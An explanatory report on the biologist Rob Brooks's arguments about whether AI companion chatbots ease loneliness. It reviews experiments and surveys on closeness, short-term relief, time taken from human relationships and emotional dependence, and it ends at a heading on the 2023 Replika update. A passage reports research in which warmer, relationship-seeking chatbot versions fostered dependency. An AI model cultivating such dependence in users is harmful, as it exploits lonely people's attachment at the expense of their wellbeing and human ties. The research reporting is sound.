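# Rob Brooks on whether AI companions help lonely people

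## Who Rob Brooks is and why he thinks people grow close to chatbots

Rob Brooks is an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney who studies how people make friends with machines and sometimes fall in love with them. He thinks a chatbot friend or partner can ease loneliness in people who have nothing better, but can also take time from human relationships, cause real grief and change what people expect of one another. He expressed both hope and concern in *Artificial Intimacy News #18*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter. He welcomed research on the benefits that Indonesian migrant workers in Hong Kong draw from AI companionship, and a few lines later predicted that conversational technologies would behave like "social media on steroids".

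Brooks came to the subject from the study of sex in animals. His university profile, UNSW's *Scientia Professor Robert Clinton Brooks*, describes research on mate choice, sexual conflict and ageing, mostly in guppies, field crickets and mice. He founded the university's Evolution and Ecology Research Centre and directed it from 2007 to 2019, according to the podcast Better Thinking. His first book, *Sex, Genes & Rock 'n' Roll* (2011), applied evolutionary thinking to modern life. His second, *Artificial Intimacy* (2021), applied it to technologies that engage the human capacities for making friends, growing close, falling in love and having sex. He calls these technologies "artificial intimacy", though he says in *Artificial Intimacy News #19* that he did not coin the phrase.

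Kucirkova (2021) reviewed the book, praising its history of how sexual practices change with technology but questioning whether it fully addressed the social and ethical issues. Brooks has kept writing about those issues in essays for The Conversation and Quillette and, since March 2025, in the newsletter, which comes out about every two weeks. In mid-2026 he was working on another book.

In *Sex bots, virtual friends, VR lovers* (The Next Web, 2021), Brooks sorted artificial intimacy into three kinds. Digital lovers serve sexual needs and include sex robots, virtual-reality pornography and AI-enhanced sex toys. Algorithmic matchmakers connect people with dates, as Tinder does, or with friends, as social media platforms do. Virtual friends are chatbots or characters that a person talks to as a friend. Brooks included therapy apps, video-game characters, girlfriend and boyfriend chatbots,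 and voice assistants such as Alexa in this group. He expected virtual friends and digital lovers to merge over time.

This report is about virtual friends, which most people now call "AI companions". The term covers any chatbot people use for friendship, emotional support or romance, whether or not its maker built it for that.

### Loneliness and social isolation

Loneliness is the distressing feeling of having less company, or poorer company, than one wants. Social isolation is having little contact with other people, however one feels about it. People can be isolated without being lonely, like a widower who sees his daughter once a week and likes it that way. A student who shares a flat with four others but can't confide in any of them is lonely despite the company. In Quillette's *My Friend the Chatbot* (2024), Brooks describes men his own age in a similar position, who look through their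 contacts and struggle to think who they would call if they really needed someone.

The student's case seems to be common in the US. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* reports that 12% of US adults had no close friends by 2021, up from 3% in 1990, and that 40% of Americans longed to be closer to their friends. If both figures describe the same population, most people who want more closeness already have at least one close friend.

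A chatbot is not a human contact, so talking to one cannot in itself make anybody less isolated. It can affect how lonely people feel, and they may feel less lonely while their isolation stays the same or gets worse.

### From grooming to talking machines

Brooks begins his explanation of why people grow close to chatbots with monkeys and apes, which build alliances by grooming one another. According to his 2021 essay, they spend about a fifth of their waking hours on it. Humans, he argues, build alliances mostly by talking, and above all by gossiping. Gossip takes time and attention, as grooming does, but it also carries news of who did what to whom. Brooks calls gossip an algorithmic process, meaning a procedure that turns information about people into knowledge of one's social world. If the procedure has regular steps, a machine with enough data on human conversation can learn them.

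Brooks writes in Quillette that the more we talk to somebody, the more each of us builds a sense of who the other is. When we talk about feelings, hopes and regrets, the other person joins our small circle of intimates.

Brooks takes his account of intimacy from the psychologists Arthur and Elaine Aron. In *I tried the Replika AI companion*, ThePrint's reprint of an essay from February 2023, he describes intimacy as forming a sense of who another person is and making it part of one's sense of oneself. The Arons also devised a way of producing intimacy quickly. They had randomly assigned pairs ask each other 36 questions, which start with the ideal dinner guest and end with what one would most regret leaving unsaid if one died that evening. Pairs who went through the more personal questions grew much closer than pairs who made small talk, and Brooks says the difference lasted for weeks. Psychologists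 measure this closeness with a row of pictures in which two circles, "self" and "other", overlap more and more, and the participant picks the picture that fits.

These steps require the other party to ask, listen, remember and disclose, or convincingly appear to, but they don't require it to have an inner life. Brooks accepts that virtual friends have no thoughts or feelings and work entirely by statistics. He says that how the friend appears to feel is what matters to most people in a conversation.

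Brooks thinks the appearance is enough because, until very recently, only humans could hold a conversation, so our ancestors did not evolve to be suspicious of other things that talk. He gave his current version of this argument in March 2026 in *Love in the Age of AI*, an interview with Becher (2026) for the technology site Built In: "Anything we can talk to, we treat it like a human." He says a machine that talks as we do has a "free pass" into that part of human psychology. He calls the habit of seeing things as people a survival instinct, because anything that can speak to you is probably a human with interests of its own.

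That remark explains why people treat a chatbot as somebody, but not why they like it, because an instinct for noticing agents with their own interests would help people deal with enemies as well as friends. The liking has to come from the earlier steps, the exchange of attention and confidences. Brooks's explanation needs both parts, and they are supported by different kinds of evidence.

### What experiments support and what evolution is supposed to explain

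Psychologists have known since the 1990s that people apply social rules to computers. In the founding experiment, published in 1994 by the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues, students took a short lesson from a desktop computer that then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the computer on the same machine gave it 5.6 on average, while those who used an identical machine in the next room gave it 4.5. People also rate a human teacher more kindly when the teacher is the one asking. Further experiments found that users applied gender stereotypes to computers and favoured a machine on their own team. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that they did so even while denying that computers deserved social treatment.

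The politeness result came from a study of twenty people, and it has not held up for desktop computers. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 participants, and both groups averaged 5.7. Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves had given an evolutionary explanation much like Brooks's. They argued that for thousands of years only living creatures, and mostly humans, showed rich social behaviour, so the brain responds to social cues automatically and has had no time to adapt to computers. If that fully explained the result, Heyselaar should have found the same effect thirty years later. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once it is familiar.

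I would be too quick, though, to conclude that Brooks is wrong about chatbots.

The experiment left out nearly everything his mechanism depends on. The computer had no voice, called itself "this computer" and never hinted at a self or an emotion, whereas modern companion apps have a voice and present a self and emotions. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that the core assumption remains valid but may not hold for desktop computers. Heyselaar cites a more relevant warning, a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and rated its intimacy and likability lower with each interaction. That chatbot predates today's language models, so the decline may have more to do with dull conversation than with fading instinct.

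"No guard" is also too strong if it means that the brain doesn't register any difference between a chatbot and a human. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) describes brain-imaging work in which people's ratings didn't separate the two, but a computer program could tell which one they had been dealing with from activity in regions people use to think about other minds. However, Brooks says that people lack resistance to chatbots, and registering that a speaker is artificial is not the same as resisting it.

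The evolutionary steps are inferences. Experiments can show that people respond socially to a talking machine, but not why the response arose. Children learn to talk from other people, so they could learn from experience alone to expect a person behind a voice. An inherited response and a learned one look alike in today's adults. The difference should show in children who grow up talking to machines, because a learned expectation should weaken in them much more than an inherited one. The link from grooming to gossip is also an inference, but it matters less because people could grow close through talk whatever talk originally evolved to do.

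### Closeness in people who know it is a machine

If Brooks is right, knowing that a chatbot feels nothing should not prevent attachment, because people respond without first thinking through what they are talking to. People were already growing attached to chatbots in the 1960s, when ELIZA simulated a psychotherapist with a few preprogrammed rules, according to *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025).

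The most direct test uses the Arons' own method. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 students in Germany spend about fifteen minutes taking turns answering questions with an unseen partner. The partner's answers came from either real students or a language model playing fictional students, and the researchers varied what they told participants about the source. After personal questions, participants who read the model's answers and believed a human wrote them moved up 1.33 points on the nine-picture scale of overlapping circles. Those who knew the answers came from an AI moved up 1.02 points, so the label reduced the gain in closeness by about a quarter.

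This supports Brooks's prediction, within limits. The model answered as a 25-year-old student with a biography, which is closer to reading a character than to talking with a program that identifies itself as one. It had written its answers beforehand, so it could not respond to anything the participant said. The session lasted a quarter of an hour, which is long enough to show that closeness begins but too short to show that it grows into the kind of bond that users of companion apps describe. The researchers also excluded people with mental health difficulties, some of whom may be among the most likely to turn to a companion.

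When participants in the study believed both the model and the real students were human, they felt closer to the model after personal questions, and the model's answers contained more self-disclosure. This fits the Arons' account of how closeness arises. The evidence from Brooks's own laboratory is less clear. His 2024 lecture slides, which share the title *Artificial Intimacy* with his book, summarise a then unpublished experiment with Megan Eng and Sylvia Harmon-Jones that compared chatbots disclosing a great deal about themselves with chatbots disclosing very little. The difference had no significant direct effect on closeness; the positive links in the analysis involved the amount of information exchanged and the depth of disclosure. A chatbot's disclosures may foster closeness mainly by encouraging users to disclose more themselves. Similarly, in an experiment described in PsyPost's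 *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, people opened up when a chatbot asked deeper questions, and after opening up, they found it more responsive.

Knowing why people grow close to chatbots doesn't tell us whether chatbots relieve loneliness. A lonely person has less company, or poorer company, than they want. A chatbot might narrow that gap if the person comes to count it as company. But someone who wants to matter to somebody might feel close to a chatbot and stay just as lonely. Kleinert and colleagues measured closeness but not loneliness.

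Early attempts to pool the research give a mixed answer. Wei, Xie and Cheung (2026), in *The Relation between AI-Human Interaction and Human-Human Social Connectedness*, reviewed 29 studies and could combine the results of eight. In experiments, talking to a language model was associated with better social connectedness. In surveys that questioned users once, using general-purpose chatbots had no clear link with connectedness. The two findings need not conflict, because experimenters decide who gets a chatbot, whereas the people surveyed had chosen to use one, some of them because they were lonely.

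## The case that a chatbot is better than no company

Brooks argues that many people are lonely, that some of them have nobody to talk to when they need somebody, and that a chatbot is better for them than nobody. He doesn't argue that it is as good as a friend. In his February 2023 essay he wrote that one in three people in industrialised countries is lonely, and one in twelve severely so. More than a billion people worldwide report loneliness, according to a Gallup figure in Fortune (2026). In Quillette, Brooks wrote that chatting with a bot "can be better than nothing", particularly for users "who have nothing better".

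Brooks is less enthusiastic about virtual friends for himself. In 2021 he tried Replika, an app in which each user designs a companion, and made one with green hair and violet eyes that he called Hope. He found Hope fun to talk to and thought it showed about the right amount of empathy. He could ignore it for years and then pick up where he had left off, which he counts as an advantage. But he never longed to chat with it. He missed being surprised by wit, sudden disagreement or the discovery of something in common, and guaranteed validation didn't thrill him. He wrote that perhaps he isn't lonely enough. If so, his own trial can't test his argument, which is about lonelier people.

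Whether a chatbot is better than no company depends on what study participants do instead of talking to it. This comparison condition might be sitting alone, watching videos, keeping a journal or texting a stranger, and a chatbot may reduce loneliness more than one of these but less than another. The answer also depends on when researchers measure loneliness, because a chat could cheer somebody up for an hour and leave them just as lonely a month later.

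### Relief after a single conversation

The best evidence for Brooks comes from experiments that measured loneliness straight after a chat. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend fifteen minutes chatting with a friendly, talkative chatbot, messaging another participant, using YouTube, or being alone without any device, person or pet. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

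| How participants spent fifteen minutes | Participants | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Texting another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about seven points with either the chatbot or a person. It rose by five in people who did nothing, so the chatbot did much better than doing nothing, partly because spending a quarter of an hour alone without a phone makes people lonelier. Few lonely people spend their evenings that way. Watching YouTube is closer to what they would otherwise do, and loneliness fell by three points in the people who watched it. With only 37 people in that group, the fall could be due to chance, but that doesn't prove that YouTube has no effect or that the chatbot has a larger one.

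The researchers excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey. The results held when they put those people back in.

A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, compared three chatbots running on the same language model. One was a caring companion, one was a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, and one would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after people talked to the companion and by 2.1 after they talked to the assistant, and it hardly changed with the third chatbot. People who talked to the companion scored 71 out of 100 on feeling heard, against 25 for the assistant. Feeling heard explained more of the difference in loneliness than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. This fits Brooks's view that people respond to how a virtual friend appears to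 feel.

Participants who have just answered questions about loneliness may guess what the researchers hope to find, so De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment, with 713 people, and asked about loneliness only at the end. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among people who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had talked to the grammar-and-arithmetic chatbot, so the relief seems to be real, at least for the first few minutes.

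### What remains the next day

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment. The final analysis included 314 people who talked to a companion for fifteen minutes a day and 362 who only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by about six points, on average, during each conversation, but most of that relief had gone by the next day's session. Loneliness also drifted down over the week in both groups, possibly because participants took the daily questions as a sign that somebody cared. So people can get the relief again each day, but the experiment gives little reason to think it builds up.

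In 2026 Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) published a trial that looked for a more lasting change. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot built to act like an ideal supportive friend. Some texted a first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. All completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

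Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing a journal sentence did, but it left students in a less negative mood, which agrees with what De Freitas and colleagues found. A chat improves how people feel at the time, but two weeks of chats leave them about as lonely as before. Brooks's comparison of virtual friends to junk food, which satisfies some appetites and gives partial nourishment, fits these results well.

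Writing one sentence a day in a journal is about as close to doing nothing as a trial can get without making people miserable. The UBC result therefore seriously weakens the claim that chatbots are "better than nothing", if that means they bring lasting relief.

It is less of a problem for Brooks's claim about people with no alternative, because first-year students are surrounded by potential friends. Dunn herself says that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. The comparison may also have been uneven. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to chatbots, points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations.

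The meeting may have given the human partners a head start, but it can't explain why Sam did no better than a journal. That might be because Sam had a poor memory.

The trial is also relevant to Brooks's assumption that some people have nothing better than a chatbot. The students who benefited had only a stranger to text, and they were the most likely to keep up the habit after the study ended. A university can pair up first-year students at almost no cost, so a student who seems to have only a chatbot may just need an introduction. Introductions are less useful to people who are housebound or awake at three in the morning.

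### Who has nothing better

Loneliness is part of the appeal of AI companions. De Freitas and colleagues found that about a fifth of Replika's App Store reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. It is harder to say whether these lonely users lack human company.

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. On a standard scale, 90% were lonely and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. Yet 90% also reported medium or high support from other people.

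People may have "nothing better" than a chatbot at a particular time more often than throughout their lives. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 14 of 59 Replika users said they had turned to the app because they were lonely. Their loneliness often came from having few chances to meet people or being very anxious in company. One 22-year-old man had been alone in a hospital.

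About 63% of the students in the Maples survey described at least one benefit of using Replika, most often having a friend or companion who was always available and didn't judge them. Thirty students, or 3%, wrote without prompting that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Among the other students, 23% said that Replika had encouraged their contact with people and 8% said that it had replaced some of that contact, while the rest mentioned neither.

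The survey had no comparison group, so nobody knows how these students would have done without the app. Maples and colleagues recruited them from a list of users, and people who find an app useless tend to leave within the first month. Replika at that time also included scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines, so the companion's friendliness may not account for all of the reported benefit. Still, for somebody alone with suicidal thoughts, the right comparison is having no company. Thirty unprompted reports are a good reason to take Brooks's argument seriously, even though they can't prove it.

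### Companionship and well-being

If chatbots make up for missing company, people with few friends should benefit most from using them as companions. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues looked for this pattern among 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people talk to characters that they or other users created. They asked participants why they used the app and how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters. They measured well-being with six questions, one of them about loneliness.

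People with fewer confidants were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship. People who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being than those who used it mainly for other reasons, such as entertainment. The gap was about the same whether people had few confidants or many, so the researchers found no sign that companionship from a chatbot makes up for a lack of friends.

The researchers also looked at self-disclosure, or how willing people were to share personal thoughts and feelings with the chatbot. Self-disclosure between people usually goes with better well-being, but among those who used Character.AI mainly for companionship, people who disclosed more had lower well-being. This pattern didn't appear when the researchers identified companionship from participants' own descriptions of their chatbots, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the overall gap.

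Users' low well-being may well have preceded their chatbot use. In chats that 237 participants donated, the most revealing conversations were largely about emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent". Somebody with that history would probably report low well-being with or without a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues accept that unhappy people may seek out companions and confide in them more. The researchers surveyed each person once, so they couldn't have seen anyone become lonelier, although the summary of Stanford University's article *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) describes users as feeling lonelier after seeking support.

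Studies that follow the same people over time can provide better evidence. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunn and her colleague Folk surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for social purposes. More chatbot use also predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but it didn't predict a fall in the broader measure of social connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says it is intuitive that lonely people turn to chatbots, but more surprising that chatbots may then make them lonelier. She and Folk urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

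The Stanford team surveyed its Character.AI users again after about a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Living with AI Companions* that heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end, once they accounted for earlier well-being and later use. People who were still heavy users after a year had lower well-being, but the researchers measured both in the same survey, so some people may have kept talking to chatbots because they felt bad. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants returned, and those who returned tended to have been less happy at the start.

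These surveys don't support the idea that chatbots make up for a lack of friends. They also can't refute it, because none of them compared isolated people who got a chatbot with similar people who didn't. A trial among housebound or elderly people would come much closer to testing Brooks's claim.

### People who find company frightening

Socially anxious people may have plenty of company within reach and still be unable to use it. Brooks doesn't discuss them separately in Quillette, but he does mention people who want a friend and don't feel up to the socialising that friendship requires. His argument extends easily enough to socially anxious people, since a chatbot offers conversation without the socialising they dread.

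A chatbot might also help lonely people practise social skills. Four of the 59 Replika users hoped to improve their social skills or learn about themselves, including an 18-year-old woman who wanted to become more confident. The closest experimental evidence comes from a randomised trial by Koegel and colleagues, in which autistic adolescents and adults practised empathetic responses with an AI program. Their responses improved significantly, according to the review *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*.

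That is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence for Brooks's claim. Autism and social anxiety are different conditions, although some people have both. The program taught a skill rather than offering friendship, and a person can learn to respond with more empathy without becoming less lonely. A companion like Hope might even be a poor teacher, because anxious people tend to fear disagreement and rejection, and they won't get used to either by talking to a chatbot that always responds with approval.

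### Whether one-sided company counts

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in 2026 that AI companions offer only an illusion of contact. If he is right, a lonely person may feel better after a chat but still lack real contact.

Brooks had already answered a similar objection in Quillette. He wrote that conversation between people is seldom symmetrical either, and gave examples that he still considers real conversations. Taylor Swift sings and talks for more than three hours to fans who can give her only the crudest feedback, yet what they feel is real. Bosses talk to employees who have less power than they do, and scammers talk to their victims while hiding what matters most.

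This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a conversation has to be equal. It doesn't answer Sparrow, because all of Brooks's examples have a person on each side. Swift can hear the crowd, and an employee can make the boss laugh or quit. The scammer example supports Sparrow's case. A man who falls for a romance scam has real feelings, but when he finds out the truth, he is unlikely to take comfort in that, and he will think he never had the relationship at all.

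Users of AI companions are in a better position than that man if they know what they are talking to. In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness fell by 6.8 points even in people who knew they were talking to an AI. It fell by 9.9 points in people who were told the chatbot was a person and believed it. That difference may mean little, because only 37% of those told this believed it, and they started out lonelier.

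The UBC trial suggests that people who talk to a chatbot may still lack the chance to support someone else. The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li thinks that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot never lets them give anything back. The trial didn't test that explanation separately. If Li is right, Brooks's examples differ from chatbots in an important way, since even a fan in the back row adds something to the concert.

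Brooks's argument doesn't need this reply, however. Loneliness is a feeling, and an illusion can ease it, if only for an evening. Someone who would otherwise have talked to no one gives up no real contact by talking to a chatbot. Sparrow's objection is much stronger when someone could have called a friend but opened the app instead.

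## Time and attention taken from human relationships

Brooks's main worry is about people who could have called a friend. He writes in Quillette that people grow close by talking, which also explains why chatbots appeal, but that time for talking is limited. Keeping a friend also takes memory, because you have to know their backstory, the good times you have had together and where your last conversation left off. Brooks says that even the most extroverted people have the headspace for only a limited number of intimates. If a virtual friend takes up some of that time and headspace, less remains for family and close friends.

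Brooks treats social media as a precedent. He writes that it spread users across "a vast tidal flat of superficial contacts", and that this often took away from their sleep and relationships. In 2024 he warned that chatbots could be the next, "far more devastating wave". His account of friendship suggests they might be worse because most social media still keeps people in some contact with each other, while time spent with a chatbot maintains no human relationship.

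People were already talking to each other less before chatbots could hold a good conversation. The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer reanalysed audio samples from more than 2,000 people who had carried recorders during the day. According to the Association for Psychological Science, she estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, or 28% overall. Pfeifer suspects that typed messages replaced some of this talk. If so, Brooks is right that technology can reduce conversation, but people were still communicating with each other in those messages.

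Brooks's argument that chatbots take time from human relationships is stronger than his argument that they take up headspace. A chatbot may need very little headspace, as his long neglect of the chatbot Hope showed, whereas a human friend expects you to remember things like their mother's illness.

### Where eleven hours a week come from

Brookings reports that Character.AI users spent an average of 93 minutes a day on it in 2024, or nearly 11 hours a week. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* gives a later figure of 80 minutes a day, from the company's chief executive, which is close to YouTube's 84 and TikTok's 95. Neither average shows what people would otherwise have done with the time.

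The app's usage figures don't show what people would otherwise have done with those 93 minutes a day. For example, a man who used to spend them watching television alone gives up only television. A man who used to spend them with friends gives up about three evenings out a week, if each lasts three and a half hours. A housebound woman with no visitors gives up no company and gains 11 hours of conversation a week.

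The first man loses company if he used to watch television with his wife, and the woman may lose some if a niece later offers to visit and she says she is busy. The second man's friends have also lost three evenings with him. Zhang and colleagues point out that when somebody turns from family or friends to a chatbot, the family or friends lose company and support as well.

Some of the time people spend with chatbots seems to come from television. The market-data firm Apptopia tracked Netflix users who downloaded Character.AI and found that their viewing fell from about 50 minutes a day to about 30 two months later. Some of them may have been tiring of Netflix anyway. Even if Character.AI caused the whole drop, 20 minutes is only about a quarter of the average user's daily time on the app.

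### From mutualism to parasitism

Brooks also makes the argument as a biologist, in a 2024 paper in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* on how AI might affect human evolution. He summarised the paper in an essay, which appears in Daily Maverick as *Smaller brains?* Biologists call a relationship between two species a mutualism when each provides something the other needs. Brooks suggests thinking of people and computers this way, since computers take over some of the work of calculating and remembering.

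A mutualist can evolve into a parasite, which lives off its host and harms it. Brooks thinks social media platforms have changed in a similar way. They began as useful ways to stay connected, then took up so much attention that many users no longer have the time they need for company and sleep. The comparison is loose, because an app has no offspring and any profit goes to the company behind it. But it explains how Brooks can both welcome and fear virtual friends, since a chatbot that helps someone through a lonely period may later cause them to lose friends.

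Brooks also speculates about distant generations. If AI affects who survives and has children, our descendants may become more solitary and feel less lonely without human company, or they may become warier of anyone they meet through a screen. Brooks doesn't claim to know which of these opposite outcomes is likelier. He quotes Douglas Adams's remark that predicting the future is "a mug's game", adds that predicting evolution is even more precarious, and admits "the very strong possibility of being wrong". His worry about people alive today doesn't depend on these predictions.

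### What happens when people give up AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether AI takes time away from human relationships, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, randomly assigning about half to stop for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites.

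Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group, by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). That group also saw more people in person. The gap in time spent socialising widened over the fortnight, although the average difference could be due to chance. Two weeks after the trial ended, the people who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely.

This supports Brooks's worry, but few of these people were using ChatGPT as a friend. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversation topics were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Asking for help is one of the ways people keep in touch, so those who ask a chatbot instead may talk less with their family and colleagues.

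The idea of a time budget is too simple, because the people who had spent the most time on AI each day gained no more from giving it up than the others did. Those who had held a ChatGPT account the longest gained the most, perhaps because they had lost the habit of asking other people.

Participants knew which group they were in, and somebody who has agreed to give up AI for two weeks may make an effort to see friends. The one-day group also lost more people before the final survey, 26% against 14%. In the two-week group, 42% of the written answers described little or no change in the person's social life.

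### Heavier use and less company

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum.

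| Comparison | Who decided | Loneliness | Socialising with people | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice rather than text | Researchers, at random | Lower | No clear difference | Lower |
| Personal topics rather than a free choice | Researchers, at random | Slightly higher | No difference reported | Lower |
| More minutes a day | Participants | Higher | Lower | Higher |

The last row describes what Brooks fears, but it is a correlation. Somebody whose relationship ended in the second week would probably become lonelier, go out less and talk to ChatGPT more, even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. The other rows are better evidence of cause, but they are imperfect because the researchers adjusted for minutes of use, and people talked for longer when they had a voice chatbot.

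Across the whole trial, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every participant had a chatbot, so the time of year, rather than the chatbots, could explain both changes. Average use was only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, less than a third of the Character.AI figure. The trial therefore can't show how 11 hours of use a week affects people.

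Surveys of heavier companion users fit Brooks's account, but the cause is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed their Character.AI users again after a year, those who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The researchers conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and low well-being, but in their estimates in-person time accounts for only a little over a quarter of the link, and the estimate for the rest is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They also asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they couldn't see whether it had fallen.

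In the study, people who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later. Someone may download an app for fun and only later start confiding in it.

An Australian survey of 387 university students found a similar trade-off in how supported people feel (Cowling, Crawford and Allen, *1 in 3 people are lonely*, 2024; *When artificial intelligence substitutes humans in higher education*, 2024). The more supported students felt by AI, the less supported they felt by friends and family. Support from people was also the strongest predictor of lower loneliness. The survey can't show that AI weakened anyone's friendships, because a student whose friends have drifted away might well turn to ChatGPT. The Replika students in the Maples survey said more often that the app had encouraged human contact than that it had replaced it.

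### Needing the chatbot

Lost time is harder to recover if a person becomes emotionally dependent on the chatbot, meaning that they need it to feel well and are distressed when it is unavailable or changed. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who talked for longer ended up more dependent, as did people who had used companion apps before. But dependence was low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Among heavy users, those given impersonal topics became more dependent than those who could talk about anything, so confiding in ChatGPT wasn't the main sign of risk.

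Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's manner can cause attachment. They adjusted one language model to produce versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

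At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap shrank to four points by the twentieth session. Their sadness when conversations ended increased over the sessions, and it increased faster with the warmer versions. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern.

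Kirk and colleagues suggest that the harm may come from crowding out healthier activities, but they didn't observe this. After a month, people with the warmer versions were neither better nor worse off in loneliness or connection to others than people with the colder ones. Attachment can therefore grow at five to ten minutes of use a day without any measurable loss of company, but this may not hold at 93 minutes a day.

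### Loneliness as a reason to call somebody

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks a chatbot could do harm even if it took up very little time. In a 2025 essay for The New Yorker, he argued that loneliness is useful because it pushes people to look for company and repair the relationships they have. He called it "a little like a toothache of the soul" (quoted in Pereira, 2025, *In the News*, a University of Toronto summary of the essay). Someone who dulls their loneliness with a chatbot every night may lose relationships they would otherwise have repaired.

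Brooks worries about how much time people spend with a chatbot, while Bloom worries about how well it relieves their loneliness. Brooks would hardly mind if someone chatted with one for ten minutes before bed, but Bloom might mind a good deal if those ten minutes were enough to stop that person from apologising to their sister.

Neither the De Freitas experiments nor the UBC trial found lasting relief from loneliness. This weakens both the case for chatbots as a remedy and the concern that they dull loneliness for long. The risk may be that people still feel lonely and turn to the chatbot again instead of a friend. Folk and Dunn found a link between chatbot use and later loneliness, which fits this possibility better than the idea that chatbots dull loneliness for long.

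A chatbot can also help with the repairs Bloom has in mind. In an experiment that Dunn and colleagues published in 2026, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and the others used AI for an unrelated task. According to the Association for Psychological Science, those who had prepared were more likely to go through with the conversation. Dunn thinks the preparation helped them work out how to start.

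Bloom makes an exception for people with little chance of human company, much as Brooks does for people with no better option. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he imagines an 80-year-old with dementia who gets no family visits and repeats themselves so much that nobody will talk to them. A chatbot would listen for hours, and Bloom asks what could be better. He worries most about young people, who he thinks need other people to disagree with them in order to improve.

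It is harder to say who else the exception covers. A man of 50 who can't think of anyone to call may have nobody, or he may have an old friend who would be glad to hear from him. If Bloom is right, loneliness is what would make him call and find out.

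## Dependence on the company, and what users come to expect of partners

Someone who relies on a chatbot for companionship also relies on the business that runs it. Many Replika users learned this in February 2023, when Luka, the company that makes the app, changed their companions without warning.

### The 2023 Replika update

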